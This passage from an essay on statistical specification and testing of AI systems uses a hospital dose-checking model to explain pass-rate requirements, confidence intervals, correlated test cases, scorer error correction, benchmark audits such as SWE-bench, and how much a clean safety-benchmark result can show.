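2. Work out how often each kind of output occurred.
3. Compare these frequencies with the target distribution. If the distance between them is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$, the check returns "true", and otherwise "false".

The check uses only outputs, so it suits programs that nobody can read, including neural networks. It always compares a program with a particular target. It also needs a large enough $n$, because a single toss of a fair coin gives 100% heads or 100% tails, neither of which is close to half and half.

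D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, give a notation that keeps expectation and observation apart. For 100 tosses of a supposedly fair coin that comes up heads 30 times, they would write

$$toss_{100} : Heads_{\widetilde{0.5}} \qquad\qquad toss_{100} : Heads_{30/100}$$

The tilde marks the expected probability, and the fraction is the observed frequency. They treat trust as a hypothesis test, in which the process passes if the observed frequency falls within a confidence interval. A fair coin would give between 40 and 60 heads in about 95% of such experiments, so this coin fails. The hospital's test would look like this:

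$$check_{1000} : Right_{\widetilde{0.99}} \qquad\qquad check_{1000} : Right_{990/1000}$$

The specification should count right outputs rather than flags. Suppose one prescription in 20 is excessive and the hospital only required the checker to flag 5% of prescriptions. A checker that flagged 5% at random would meet this target and miss 95% of the excessive doses. Counting right outputs avoids this problem, but the test then depends on the dose rule and on the scorer who applies it.

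A target distribution also limits deviation in both directions, which makes more sense for a coin than for a checker. With a target of 99% and a threshold of half a percentage point, a checker that got all 1,000 prescriptions right would fail because its score was too high. The hospital can avoid this by setting the target at 100% and the threshold at one percentage point, which amounts to a minimum of 99%.

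A coin varies by itself, whereas a checker with fixed settings may give the same answer every time it reads the same prescription. Most of the variation in the hospital's test comes from the prescriptions, so the specification has to include how someone draws them. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, build their proposal around this. It is a position paper by two machine-learning researchers and a manager at the inspection company TÜV Austria, written while the EU was still drafting its AI Act. They argue that nobody can predict the result of training a deep network by analysis, and that between three or four inputs on which it works there may be another on which it doesn't. They conclude that any relevant claim about how such a model relates to reality has to be statistical, and that trusting one requires three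 things:

- *A technical distribution.* This is a description, in words, of how to gather one random case at a time from the domain of use. It has to be clear enough for engineers who know the field but didn't build the system to understand it in the same way. For a medical system it might cover the model of X-ray machine and how staff position the patients.
- *Minimum performance requirements.* These state what to measure and the lowest acceptable values, which have to come from an analysis of the risks.
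- *A statistically valid test.* The evaluators draw fresh random cases from the distribution. No information about these cases may reach the training process, even through the engineers' heads. The paper therefore rejects fixed test sets for certification, because nobody could rule out that developers had learned something about them.

Their example is a knife whose intended purpose is "cutting vegetables" but which squashes crooked cucumbers. They would instead ask how probable it is that the knife fails to cut a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The same knife would probably have a different failure rate in a commercial kitchen or in China.

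For the dose checker, repairing the ordering software is the equivalent of moving to another kitchen. Prescriptions from before and after the repair come from different distributions, so evidence about one doesn't support a requirement stated for the other. The proposal has the advantage of making the hospital write down a condition it might never have noticed. But System B, which relies on drug names, fully meets a statistical specification that covers only prescriptions from the unrepaired software. That specification is easier to test than "the checker flags excessive doses" partly because it requires less of the checker.

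### Objections to a required rate

Suppose the hospital had set no rate before the test. It sees 990 right answers, knows that 98% would be a safe claim, and writes "the checker must be right on at least 98% of prescriptions" into the contract. The claim is probably true, but the checker could not have failed a requirement chosen to fit its results. In Turner's terms, the sentence is a theory of the checker, despite the word "must".

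A confidence interval calculated from 990 passes is the same whether or not anyone chose a threshold beforehand, so the hospital has still learned something about the checker's pass rate. But it hasn't learned that the rate is good enough. The hospital could abuse a universal specification in the same way, by removing "every other day" from the range $R$ after seeing the ten failures.

Nessler and colleagues argue that the rate must come from the risks. They observe that engineers usually treat the likelihood of a fault as a given and plan around it. For a trained model, they propose setting a target for that likelihood and testing the model against it. Suppose the hospital handles 100,000 prescriptions a year, of which 5,000 are for excessive doses, and no pharmacist reviews the ones that the checker doesn't flag. If the hospital decides that it can tolerate at most 50 unflagged overdoses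 a year, it can work out, before any vendor builds a checker, that the checker may miss at most 1% of excessive doses.

A pass rate measured in a test can also become a requirement later. If the current version scores 99% and the vendor promises that the next version will do at least as well, 99% becomes a requirement for the next version. The current version's score still doesn't show that it met a requirement, because the 99% was taken from that score.

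A different objection is that a pass rate combines missed overdoses with false alarms, so it can't show which failures are tolerable. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test prescriptions were overdoses. If all ten failures were missed overdoses, the checker missed 20% of the overdoses in the test, which would mean about 1,000 missed overdoses a year. If all ten were false alarms, it caught every overdose in the test.

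The errors may also be concentrated in one group of people. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) describes a system that sorts faces by gendered features. It can work as its makers intended and still classify a man with feminine features as a woman, and such errors could fall heavily on transgender men. Similarly, if 1% of the hospital's prescriptions were for children, a checker that was wrong about all of those and right about all the others would meet a 99% requirement.

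The hospital can answer much of this by replacing the single rate with a list:

- The checker misses at most 1% of excessive doses.
- It flags at most 2% of the other prescriptions.
- Both limits also hold for children taken separately.
- It never misses a dose of more than ten times the limit.

The last item is universal, so one failure would refute it. Each item needs enough test cases of its own. If the test includes only 50 excessive doses, a checker that misses 2% of excessive doses in general would still catch all 50 more than a third of the time. Nessler and colleagues allow evaluators to draw more cases from critical regions if they adjust the measurements and can justify the adjustment mathematically. The objection therefore counts more against a single overall rate than against statistical specifications in general, although a list covers only the kinds of failure that somebody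 thought of.

Angius and Plebe (2023), in *From Coding To Curing*, make a more basic objection. They contrast coding a model with "curing" it, which means shaping its behaviour by curating its training data. They argue that a trained model's behaviour depends far more on this data than on anything its developers wrote to meet a specification. They find that deep learning models don't count as implementations under any existing definition that relies on people's intentions, and conclude that nobody can evaluate such models for correctness, only for "experimental computational validity". If they are right, the hospital can ask how well the checker fits its needs but not whether the checker is correct.

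Buda and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that a trained model has no functional specification of its own, and they compare training to an automated version of the interviews developers use to find out what a client wants. They propose judging the training data, the training program and the resulting model together as one system. On this view, the faulty defaults in the dose checker's training data count as a design error in the whole system.

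Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, replaces the designer's intentions with the requirements of everyone who uses the system, and counts the system as correct where these requirements agree in a given context. This allows standards to change after the system is in use. It helps less when the requirements conflict, as they might if pharmacists wanted fewer false alarms and the hospital's lawyers wanted no missed overdoses.

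A simpler reply to Angius and Plebe's argument about the origins of trained models is that the hospital has a dose rule and can reject a dose checker that breaks it, however the vendor made the checker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a specification doesn't dictate how people arrive at the thing it governs. The person who found Turner's program on a piece of paper could decide to use it for greatest common divisors, and from then on judge it by the definition of a greatest common divisor, whoever wrote the program and for whatever reason.

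Their argument does affect what kind of evidence the hospital can get, since nobody can compare the checker's rule with the dose rule line by line. But the checker differs less from ordinary software than it seems to. Turner holds that once a program runs on a physical machine, the claim that it meets its specification is empirical, and only experiments can establish it.

### Tasks that resist full specification

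The simple reply works because the dose rule exists. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) discuss a system that captions photographs, for which nobody has a comparable rule. They argue that people use machine learning for such tasks precisely because no specification exists. "A blender sitting on top of a cake" is plainly a bad caption for a picture without a blender, but people disagree about which captions are good. They contrast captioning with computing taxes, where each return is right or wrong and nobody would accept a program that worked for only 98% of taxpayers. For tasks like captioning, evaluators measure how well a model fits the problem, and for some hard problems they would be happy with a model that was right 30% of the time.

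Kästner and colleagues warn against exaggerating the contrast. Most ordinary software has only an informal specification, or no written one, but its engineers could in principle supply one if a dispute arose.

The dose checker falls between captions and taxes. An instruction for 500 mg tablets might read "1–2 tabs every 4–6 h as needed". One tablet every six hours is 2,000 mg a day, and two every four hours is 6,000 mg. If the daily limit is 4,000 mg, the dose rule gives no answer until somebody decides what $D(x)$ means for a range. The hospital would probably choose the highest dose the wording permits, and this one decision would give many unclear cases a right answer. "Less if drowsy" is harder to settle this way. For such cases, the specification might count an output as right when it matches the majority verdict of a panel of pharmacists, which makes the panel part of the standard.

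Where no full rule exists, people can often state parts of one exactly. Kästner and colleagues mention fairness requirements as an example. For the dose checker, the hospital could require that:

- changing "1 g" to "1,000 mg" never changes the output;
- if the checker flags a prescription, it also flags the same prescription with more tablets.

These requirements apply to every case, so one counterexample shows that a system doesn't meet them, and a tester can look for counterexamples without knowing the right answer to any prescription. It may also be possible to prove mathematically that a system meets some such requirements. But meeting these two isn't enough. System B meets both because it ignores the amounts, and a checker that never flags anything also meets both.

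General-purpose models have no single task to write a rule for. Some developers instead publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that describe how their models should behave. These documents combine a few absolute prohibitions with defaults and broad aims such as honesty. An absolute prohibition is a universal specification, so one confirmed violation refutes the claim that a model meets it.

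To test for honesty, an evaluator has to choose prompts and find a judge, often another model, to decide which answers comply. If the evaluator wrote the prompts to provoke violations, a 95% compliance rate doesn't estimate how often the model complies in ordinary use. Developers also revise their specifications. If a revision permits something the model was already doing, the compliance rate goes up even though the model hasn't changed. Anyone comparing rates over time should therefore use the same version of the specification throughout.

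### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines the *intended purpose* of an AI system as the use for which its provider intends it, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider, here the vendor, states this purpose in the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. What the hospital wants from the checker is not part of the definition. If the vendor's documents describe the checker as a second opinion for pharmacists, that is its intended purpose, even on a ward that uses it to decide which prescriptions a pharmacist sees.

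An intended purpose is closer to a function claim than to a specification. "Flagging excessive doses on adult wards" includes a use and a setting, but no rate and no way of drawing test cases. Nessler and colleagues criticised the 2023 draft for this reason, and complained that it called for extensive documentation without setting a testable level of quality.

The criticism still applies in part. Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. This rules out a threshold that the vendor picks after seeing the score. But the Act sets no figure, and a vendor could comply with the wording by choosing a low one. (It separately requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use.)

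Since sales materials count, a careless brochure can change what the vendor is accountable for. If the vendor writes in it that the checker "catches every excessive dose", it has made a universal claim that a single missed overdose in the hospital's test would refute.

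## Calculating the failure rate from the test results

A contract that requires the checker to be right on at least 98% of prescriptions covers every prescription from the stated source, but the hospital has tested only 1,000 of them. The checker failed on ten, and a second test on another 1,000 would probably produce a different number of failures. Before comparing its result with the contract, the hospital has to work out which true failure rates could plausibly have produced ten failures.

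### An interval for ten failures in 1,000 trials

Assume for now that the trials are independent and that each one fails with the same probability $p$. The chance of exactly $k$ failures is then

$$\Pr(X = k) = \binom{1000}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{1000-k}.$$

In 1934 Clopper and Pearson published what statisticians call the *exact interval* for such data. At 95% confidence its limits are:

- the failure rate at which ten *or more* failures would occur in only 2.5% of tests, which is 0.48%;
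- the failure rate at which ten *or fewer* failures would occur in only 2.5% of tests, which is 1.83%.

Expressed as a pass rate, the interval is 98.17% to 99.52%. All of it is above 98%, so the test supports the claim that the system meets a 98% requirement. The test doesn't show whether the system meets a 99% requirement, because 99% falls inside the interval.

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, turn this comparison into an index:

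$$C = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{required rate}}{\text{observed rate} - \text{lower limit of the interval}}.$$

The index is above 1 when the whole interval lies above the requirement. For the hospital, the index is about 1.2 if the requirement is 98% and zero if it is 99%. Albertini and colleagues tried the method on a fraud detector that had to catch 98% of frauds, and on a system that estimated free deck space on oil platforms and had to be right on 70% of images.

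Evaluators often use a simpler formula, the Wald interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate in $n$ trials. It gives 0.38% to 1.62% here. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated many tests with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With high pass rates and fewer than 50 cases, the Wald interval often contained it less than 90% of the time, and occasionally less than 60%. The exact interval always contained it at least 95% of the time, but was slightly wider than necessary. For the hospital's 1,000 trials, the choice of interval doesn't change the conclusion about either requirement.

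Checking the hospital's limit on missed overdoses requires a separate interval, based only on the excessive doses in the test. If the checker missed five out of 50, the interval for its miss rate would run from 3.3% to 21.8%.

### What the 95% refers to

Under the usual definition, which *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* takes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, the 95% describes the procedure used to calculate the interval. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this checker's failure rate is between 0.48% and 1.83%. If 1,000 hospitals each ran a test like this one and calculated an exact interval, about 950 or more of the intervals would contain the true rate. No hospital could tell from its interval alone whether that interval contained the true rate.

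*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. The hospital's calculation assumes that the trials are independent, the scorer makes no mistakes, and the cases come from the source the claim is about. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that the misreading is prevalent in every population researchers have studied, including people with long experience.

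A Bayesian interval does give a probability that the true failure rate lies inside it. To calculate one, the hospital needs a *prior distribution*, which describes how probable it considered each failure rate before the test. If it considered all failure rates equally probable, its 95% interval after ten failures in 1,000 would be 0.55% to 1.83%, almost the same as the exact one. The hospital could also answer the questions its managers ask, such as how probable it is that the failure rate is below 2% (about 99%) or below 1% (about 42%).

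A different prior would give a different result. Suppose an earlier version of the checker failed 30 trials out of 1,000, and the hospital gives that record the same weight as the new test. The interval becomes roughly 1.5% to 2.7%, which no longer supports the claim that the checker meets the 98% requirement. Equal weight would be reasonable if the vendor had only changed the packaging since then, but unfair if the vendor had rebuilt the checker. The Bayesian method requires the hospital to state this judgement openly, but the vendor may disagree with it.

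### When test cases resemble one another

Suppose the hospital's staff had written only 100 prescription templates and made ten test cases from each by changing the drug and tablet strength. A checker that misreads "every other day" would probably fail several of the cases with that phrase. Ten failures might then come from two or three misreadings, and a test built from other templates could have produced no misreadings or a dozen.

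Statisticians measure this resemblance by the *intra-class correlation* $\rho$, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between templates. If the hospital's ten failures all fell on three templates, five on one, three on another and two on the last, $\rho$ would be about 0.3. With $B$ cases per template, the variance of the measured rate rises by a factor known as the *design effect*:

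$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (B-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7.$$

The 1,000 cases therefore carry about as much information as $1{,}000 / 3.7 \approx 270$ independent ones. Anglin puts this *effective sample size* into another standard interval, named after Edwin Wilson:

$$\frac{n\hat p + \tfrac12 z^2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \tfrac14 z^2}}{n+z^2}.$$

With $n = 270$, $\hat p = 0.01$ and $z = 1.96$, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.1%. The observed pass rate is still 99%, but the test no longer supports the claim that the true rate is at least 98%.

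More cases from the same templates would barely help. The effective sample size could never exceed $100/0.3$, or about 333, however many variants the staff made, and supporting the 98% claim at this pass rate would require about 750. The hospital would have to write new templates or, better, draw real prescriptions at random. Even then, one doctor's prescriptions may resemble each other more than they resemble a colleague's.

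AI evaluations often have this structure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) cites reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, and recommends standard errors that account for this grouping. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the prompts in safety benchmarks typically come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases.

Kaur also warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a model that represents the dependence directly, such as a beta-binomial, in which each template has its own failure rate. The CDC, the US public health agency, does use an exact interval adapted in this way for its survey percentages, and describes it as generally conservative. Neither approach would make the test results here support the 98% claim.

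### Constant and intermittent failures

Two checkers can have the same 1% failure rate and behave very differently. Checker C fails every time on one prescription in 100 and never on the others. Checker D has a 1% chance of failing on every run, whichever prescription it reads. If the hospital runs each of its 1,000 prescriptions once, it should expect about ten failures from either. Running each prescription ten times separates them:

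| Expected result of ten runs on each of 1,000 prescriptions | Checker C | Checker D |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 10,000 runs | 100 | 100 |
| Prescriptions with at least one failure | 10 | 96 |
| Prescriptions that fail all ten runs | 10 | 0 |

A quicker check is to rerun only the prescriptions that failed. C would fail all ten again, while D would have about a 90% chance of passing all ten.

The difference affects which patients are at risk and how the hospital can protect them. C misreads the same prescriptions every time, so running it again does not protect those patients, while everyone else is safe from its errors. The hospital may be able to find what the failing prescriptions have in common and send all prescriptions of that kind to a pharmacist. D's failures are not tied to particular prescriptions, but the hospital can reduce them by repeating the check. If it ran D three times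 on each prescription and took the majority answer, the failure rate would fall from 1% to about 0.03%, provided that the runs were independent.

Independence also determines what a 1% failure rate means over many uses. The probability that 100 independent uses all succeed is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

A checker that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of checking 100 prescriptions without a mistake. Given the uncertainty in the hospital's estimate, that chance could be as low as 16% or as high as 62%. This calculation applies to both checkers if the 100 prescriptions are separate random draws. For one prescription that comes up for renewal 100 times, it applies only to D. C would have a 99% chance of being right on all 100 renewals and a 1% chance of being wrong on all of them.

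The hospital can't treat 10,000 runs on 1,000 prescriptions as 10,000 independent trials, because runs on the same prescription may be correlated. For C, $\rho$ is 1, so ten runs on a prescription provide no more information about the failure rate across prescriptions than one run. For D, $\rho$ is 0, so each run counts as an independent trial. To account for this correlation, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in LLMs, recommends averaging the runs for each item before calculating uncertainty. Real systems tend to fall between C and D. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when LLMs name individual people, had 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407.

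*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested how much a few runs can miss. Broadwater gave about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, to the models GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. He first ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least random word choice. He then ran each one 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

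In the three-run test, 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs had no failures, while several prompts failed all three times. The average failure rate was 14.4%. With more runs, some prompts that had looked safe failed intermittently, and models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. In a separate calibration test of the Gemma model, with 100 runs per prompt at each temperature, the failure rate was 7.6% at temperature 1 and still 5.5% at temperature 0, the least random setting.

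Broadwater concludes that a few runs systematically underestimate the risk. They do underestimate the number of prompts that *can* fail, since a prompt with a 5% failure probability has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row, but the claim is doubtful for the average failure rate. If the scoring stays the same, three runs per prompt give a noisy estimate of that average, and extra runs make the estimate more precise without raising it in expectation. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the models it tested were old or small by late 2026, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Its design would still suit the dose checker well.

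Evaluators who use repeated runs also need to say what they counted. In a model card that Kaur discusses, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The exact confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were. Readers therefore can't work out from these numbers how often users would receive a harmful response.

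### Mistakes by the scorer

All the calculations so far treat the scorer's verdicts as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, present a correction for the case where an LLM does the scoring, and it works equally well for a pharmacist. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the scorer passes a correct output, and $q_0$ the probability that the scorer fails a wrong one. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the expected observed pass rate is

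$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta),$$

because the scorer passes most of the correct outputs and may also pass some of the wrong ones. Solving for $\theta$ gives an estimate that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose the hospital's pharmacist wrongly fails 1% of correct outputs but catches every wrong one. Then $q_1 = 0.99$ and $q_0 = 1$, and the corrected pass rate is $0.99/0.99 = 1$. On average, this pharmacist would fail 1% of the outputs of a checker that was always correct, so the hospital's ten failures could all be the pharmacist's mistakes.

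The opposite mistake, passing a wrong output, has less effect at high pass rates because there are few wrong outputs to pass. If the pharmacist never failed a correct output but passed one wrong output in five, a measured failure rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 1.25%. At low pass rates, passing wrong outputs has the larger effect. Lee and colleagues describe an LLM scorer that wrongly fails 10% of correct outputs and wrongly passes 30% of incorrect ones. Its scores are too low for models with a true accuracy above 75% and too high for models below that.

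In practice somebody has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$, by comparing the scorer's verdicts with more reliable ones on $m_1$ correct outputs and $m_0$ wrong outputs. The uncertainty in these estimates carries over to the result:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1)^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

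Suppose a panel of senior pharmacists checks the scorer on 200 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones. The scorer wrongly fails two of the correct outputs and makes no mistakes on the wrong ones. The last term in the brackets is then five times the first, so most of the uncertainty comes from the scorer and not from the number of prescriptions. An adjusted interval that Lee and colleagues recommend puts the true pass rate between about 98.5% and 100%. The hospital would gain more by checking the scorer on more outputs than by testing the system on more prescriptions.

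The correction becomes unreliable when the scorer is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with $1/J^2$, where $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$. For a scorer that is right only 60% of the time on both kinds of output, $J$ is 0.2 and this factor is 25. The paper also shows that using one pair of error rates for two models can bias the comparison between them if the scorer's actual error rates differ by model.

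### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Automated tests can also score answers wrongly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. By early 2026 the best score had risen to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

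OpenAI found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. Some tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so many valid solutions failed with an import error. Other tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A score of 80.9% means about 95 failures, so flawed tests could account for a large part of them.

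OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after conducting a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, and human engineers found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

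This time the flaws ran in both directions. Besides tests that reject correct solutions, the reviewers found tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. The human engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. Since the best model scored 80.3% and only about 70% of the tasks are sound, it must have passed a good number of broken ones. (Some of those passes may have come from models having seen the original solutions, which is a different problem.)

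OpenAI has an interest in these findings because it sells models and publishes their scores on such tests. The second audit has some outside support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post that covers the whole set, classes 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That figure doesn't count weak tests, so it is roughly consistent with OpenAI's.

OpenAI's first audit started from problems that a model had failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient. The hospital could easily repeat this mistake. If a second pharmacist rechecks only the ten failures, the pass rate can go up but not down. The second pharmacist should also recheck a random sample of the 990 passes. If one of 100 sampled passes turned out to be wrong, that would suggest about ten wrong passes in all, roughly doubling the number of failures.

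## Judging a test that found no failures

Suppose the vendor retrains the checker to read "every other day" correctly, and the hospital tests the new version on 1,000 fresh prescriptions. The pharmacist finds no failures. The Wald formula would give an interval of 0% to 0% for the failure rate, even though a checker that fails on one prescription in 10,000 would also show no failures in about nine out of ten such tests.

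### The rule of three

If trials are independent and each one fails with probability $p$, all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely, so the hospital can rule it out. At 95% confidence, the highest rate it can't rule out is the one that would produce a clean result in 5% of tests:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

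$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 trials, the one-sided limit is 0.3%, while the two-sided exact interval would extend to 0.37%. The result therefore supports the claim that the new version is right on at least 99% of prescriptions, which the earlier test couldn't settle. But at a failure rate of 0.3%, a hospital that handles 100,000 prescriptions a year would get 300 wrong answers.

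The hospital has to apply the rule separately to each item in its specification. If 50 of the 1,000 prescriptions were excessive, the checker could catch all 50 and still have a miss rate of up to 5.8%, or about 290 missed overdoses a year. To support a claim that it meets the hospital's 1% limit on misses, the checker would have to catch 299 excessive doses in a row, and a random sample would need about 6,000 prescriptions to include that many. If only three doses in the test were more than ten times the dose limit, the checker could catch all three and still have a miss rate of up to 63% for such doses.

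*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same arithmetic to engineers who assess safety-critical software. They need 3,000 uses without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, or 4,600 to claim it with 99% confidence. Any failure during those uses must have been noticed, and future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. In the paper's example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. A long record of normal operation may contain no such inputs, and the software would fail in a new application where they occasionally occurred.

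A test with no failures also can't show whether similar cases tend to fail together. If the hospital's staff had built this test from 100 templates, and the design effect were 3.7 as before, the 1,000 cases would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be roughly 1.1%.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur thinks some critics go too far in concluding that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and she calculates how much a test with no failures can show. AdvBench, a widely used set of prompts for provoking harmful outputs, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59.4% chance of the same result. Getting that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts,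 more than any of the eight test sets in her review contains. For a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large.

To measure how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another, she uses the *likelihood ratio*:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{result} \mid \text{higher failure rate})}{\Pr(\text{result} \mid \text{lower failure rate})}.$$

Anyone who had odds in mind for the higher rate before the test should multiply them by $\Lambda$ afterwards. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. For a clean sheet on 520 prompts, with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%,

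$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result with no failures gives a ratio of 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most that any one result could shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a run with no failures, so that result sets the ceiling on evidence for safety. Rescoring or averaging the same outputs can't raise it. Even 100,000 trials without a failure can't halve the odds of a failure rate below about one in 72,000 relative to a rate half as high.

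How small the ratio needs to be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator starts with even odds that the system is safe and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, the regulator needs a ratio of 0.01 or less to approve release. Reaching that ratio takes 915 trials without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

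### A clean sheet against a single failure

Kaur also compares the evidence in a clean sheet with the evidence in a test that found exactly one failure. For the hospital's 1,000 trials, the comparison comes out like this:

| Failure rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | favours 0.5% by a factor of 154 | favours 0.5% by a factor of 77 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | favours 0.05% by a factor of 1.65 | favours 0.1% by a factor of 1.21 |
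| 0.01% or 0.005% | favours 0.005% by a factor of 1.05 | favours 0.01% by a factor of 1.90 |

A test with no failures is strong evidence only if failures were likely. At a failure rate of 1%, the hospital should expect ten failures in 1,000 trials, so finding none would be remarkable. At 0.01% it should expect a tenth of a failure, so finding none is the usual result. Suppose the hospital is comparing two rates this low, one twice the other. A single failure would double the odds of the higher rate, and the 999 passes would then reduce them. When failures are very rare, the passes reduce the odds by almost nothing, so nearly all of the doubling remains.

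In this comparison, finding no failures and finding a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate would produce an average of about 0.69 failures in the test. That rate is 0.133% for 520 prompts and 0.069% for the hospital's 1,000 prescriptions. Finding no failures is the stronger evidence when the higher rate is above that level, and finding a single failure is stronger when it is below.

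In the top row of the table, even one failure is evidence for the lower failure rate, because the hospital should have expected ten failures at the higher rate and five at the lower. Finding no failures outweighs finding one only because it is stronger evidence for the same conclusion. The crossing point also depends on comparing a failure rate with half that rate. If one of the hypotheses is that the checker never fails, a single confirmed failure always outweighs a test with no failures.

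Searching for failures can take much less work than random sampling. Suppose an expert spends a day trying to make the checker fail, and would succeed with 90% of unacceptable checkers but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the expert finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. By Kaur's calculation, random testing would need about 4,400 clean trials to reach the same ratio when the failure rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. The whole day counts as one trial, however many prescriptions the expert tries, because each attempt builds on the last. The hospital would also need to know both of the expert's success rates, and could estimate the rate for unacceptable checkers by having the expert test checkers with known faults. If the expert could also make 85% of acceptable checkers fail, the ratio would be only 0.67.

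Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and claims no novelty for it. Her contribution is to show evaluators, before they run a test, what it could establish. The results assume that trials are approximately independent and that the scoring rule is fixed, since a stricter rule would count more outputs as failures and raise the failure rate. Her examples use assumed failure rates, so they show what a test of a given size could detect, not how often any model fails.

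### The same dispute over ordinary software

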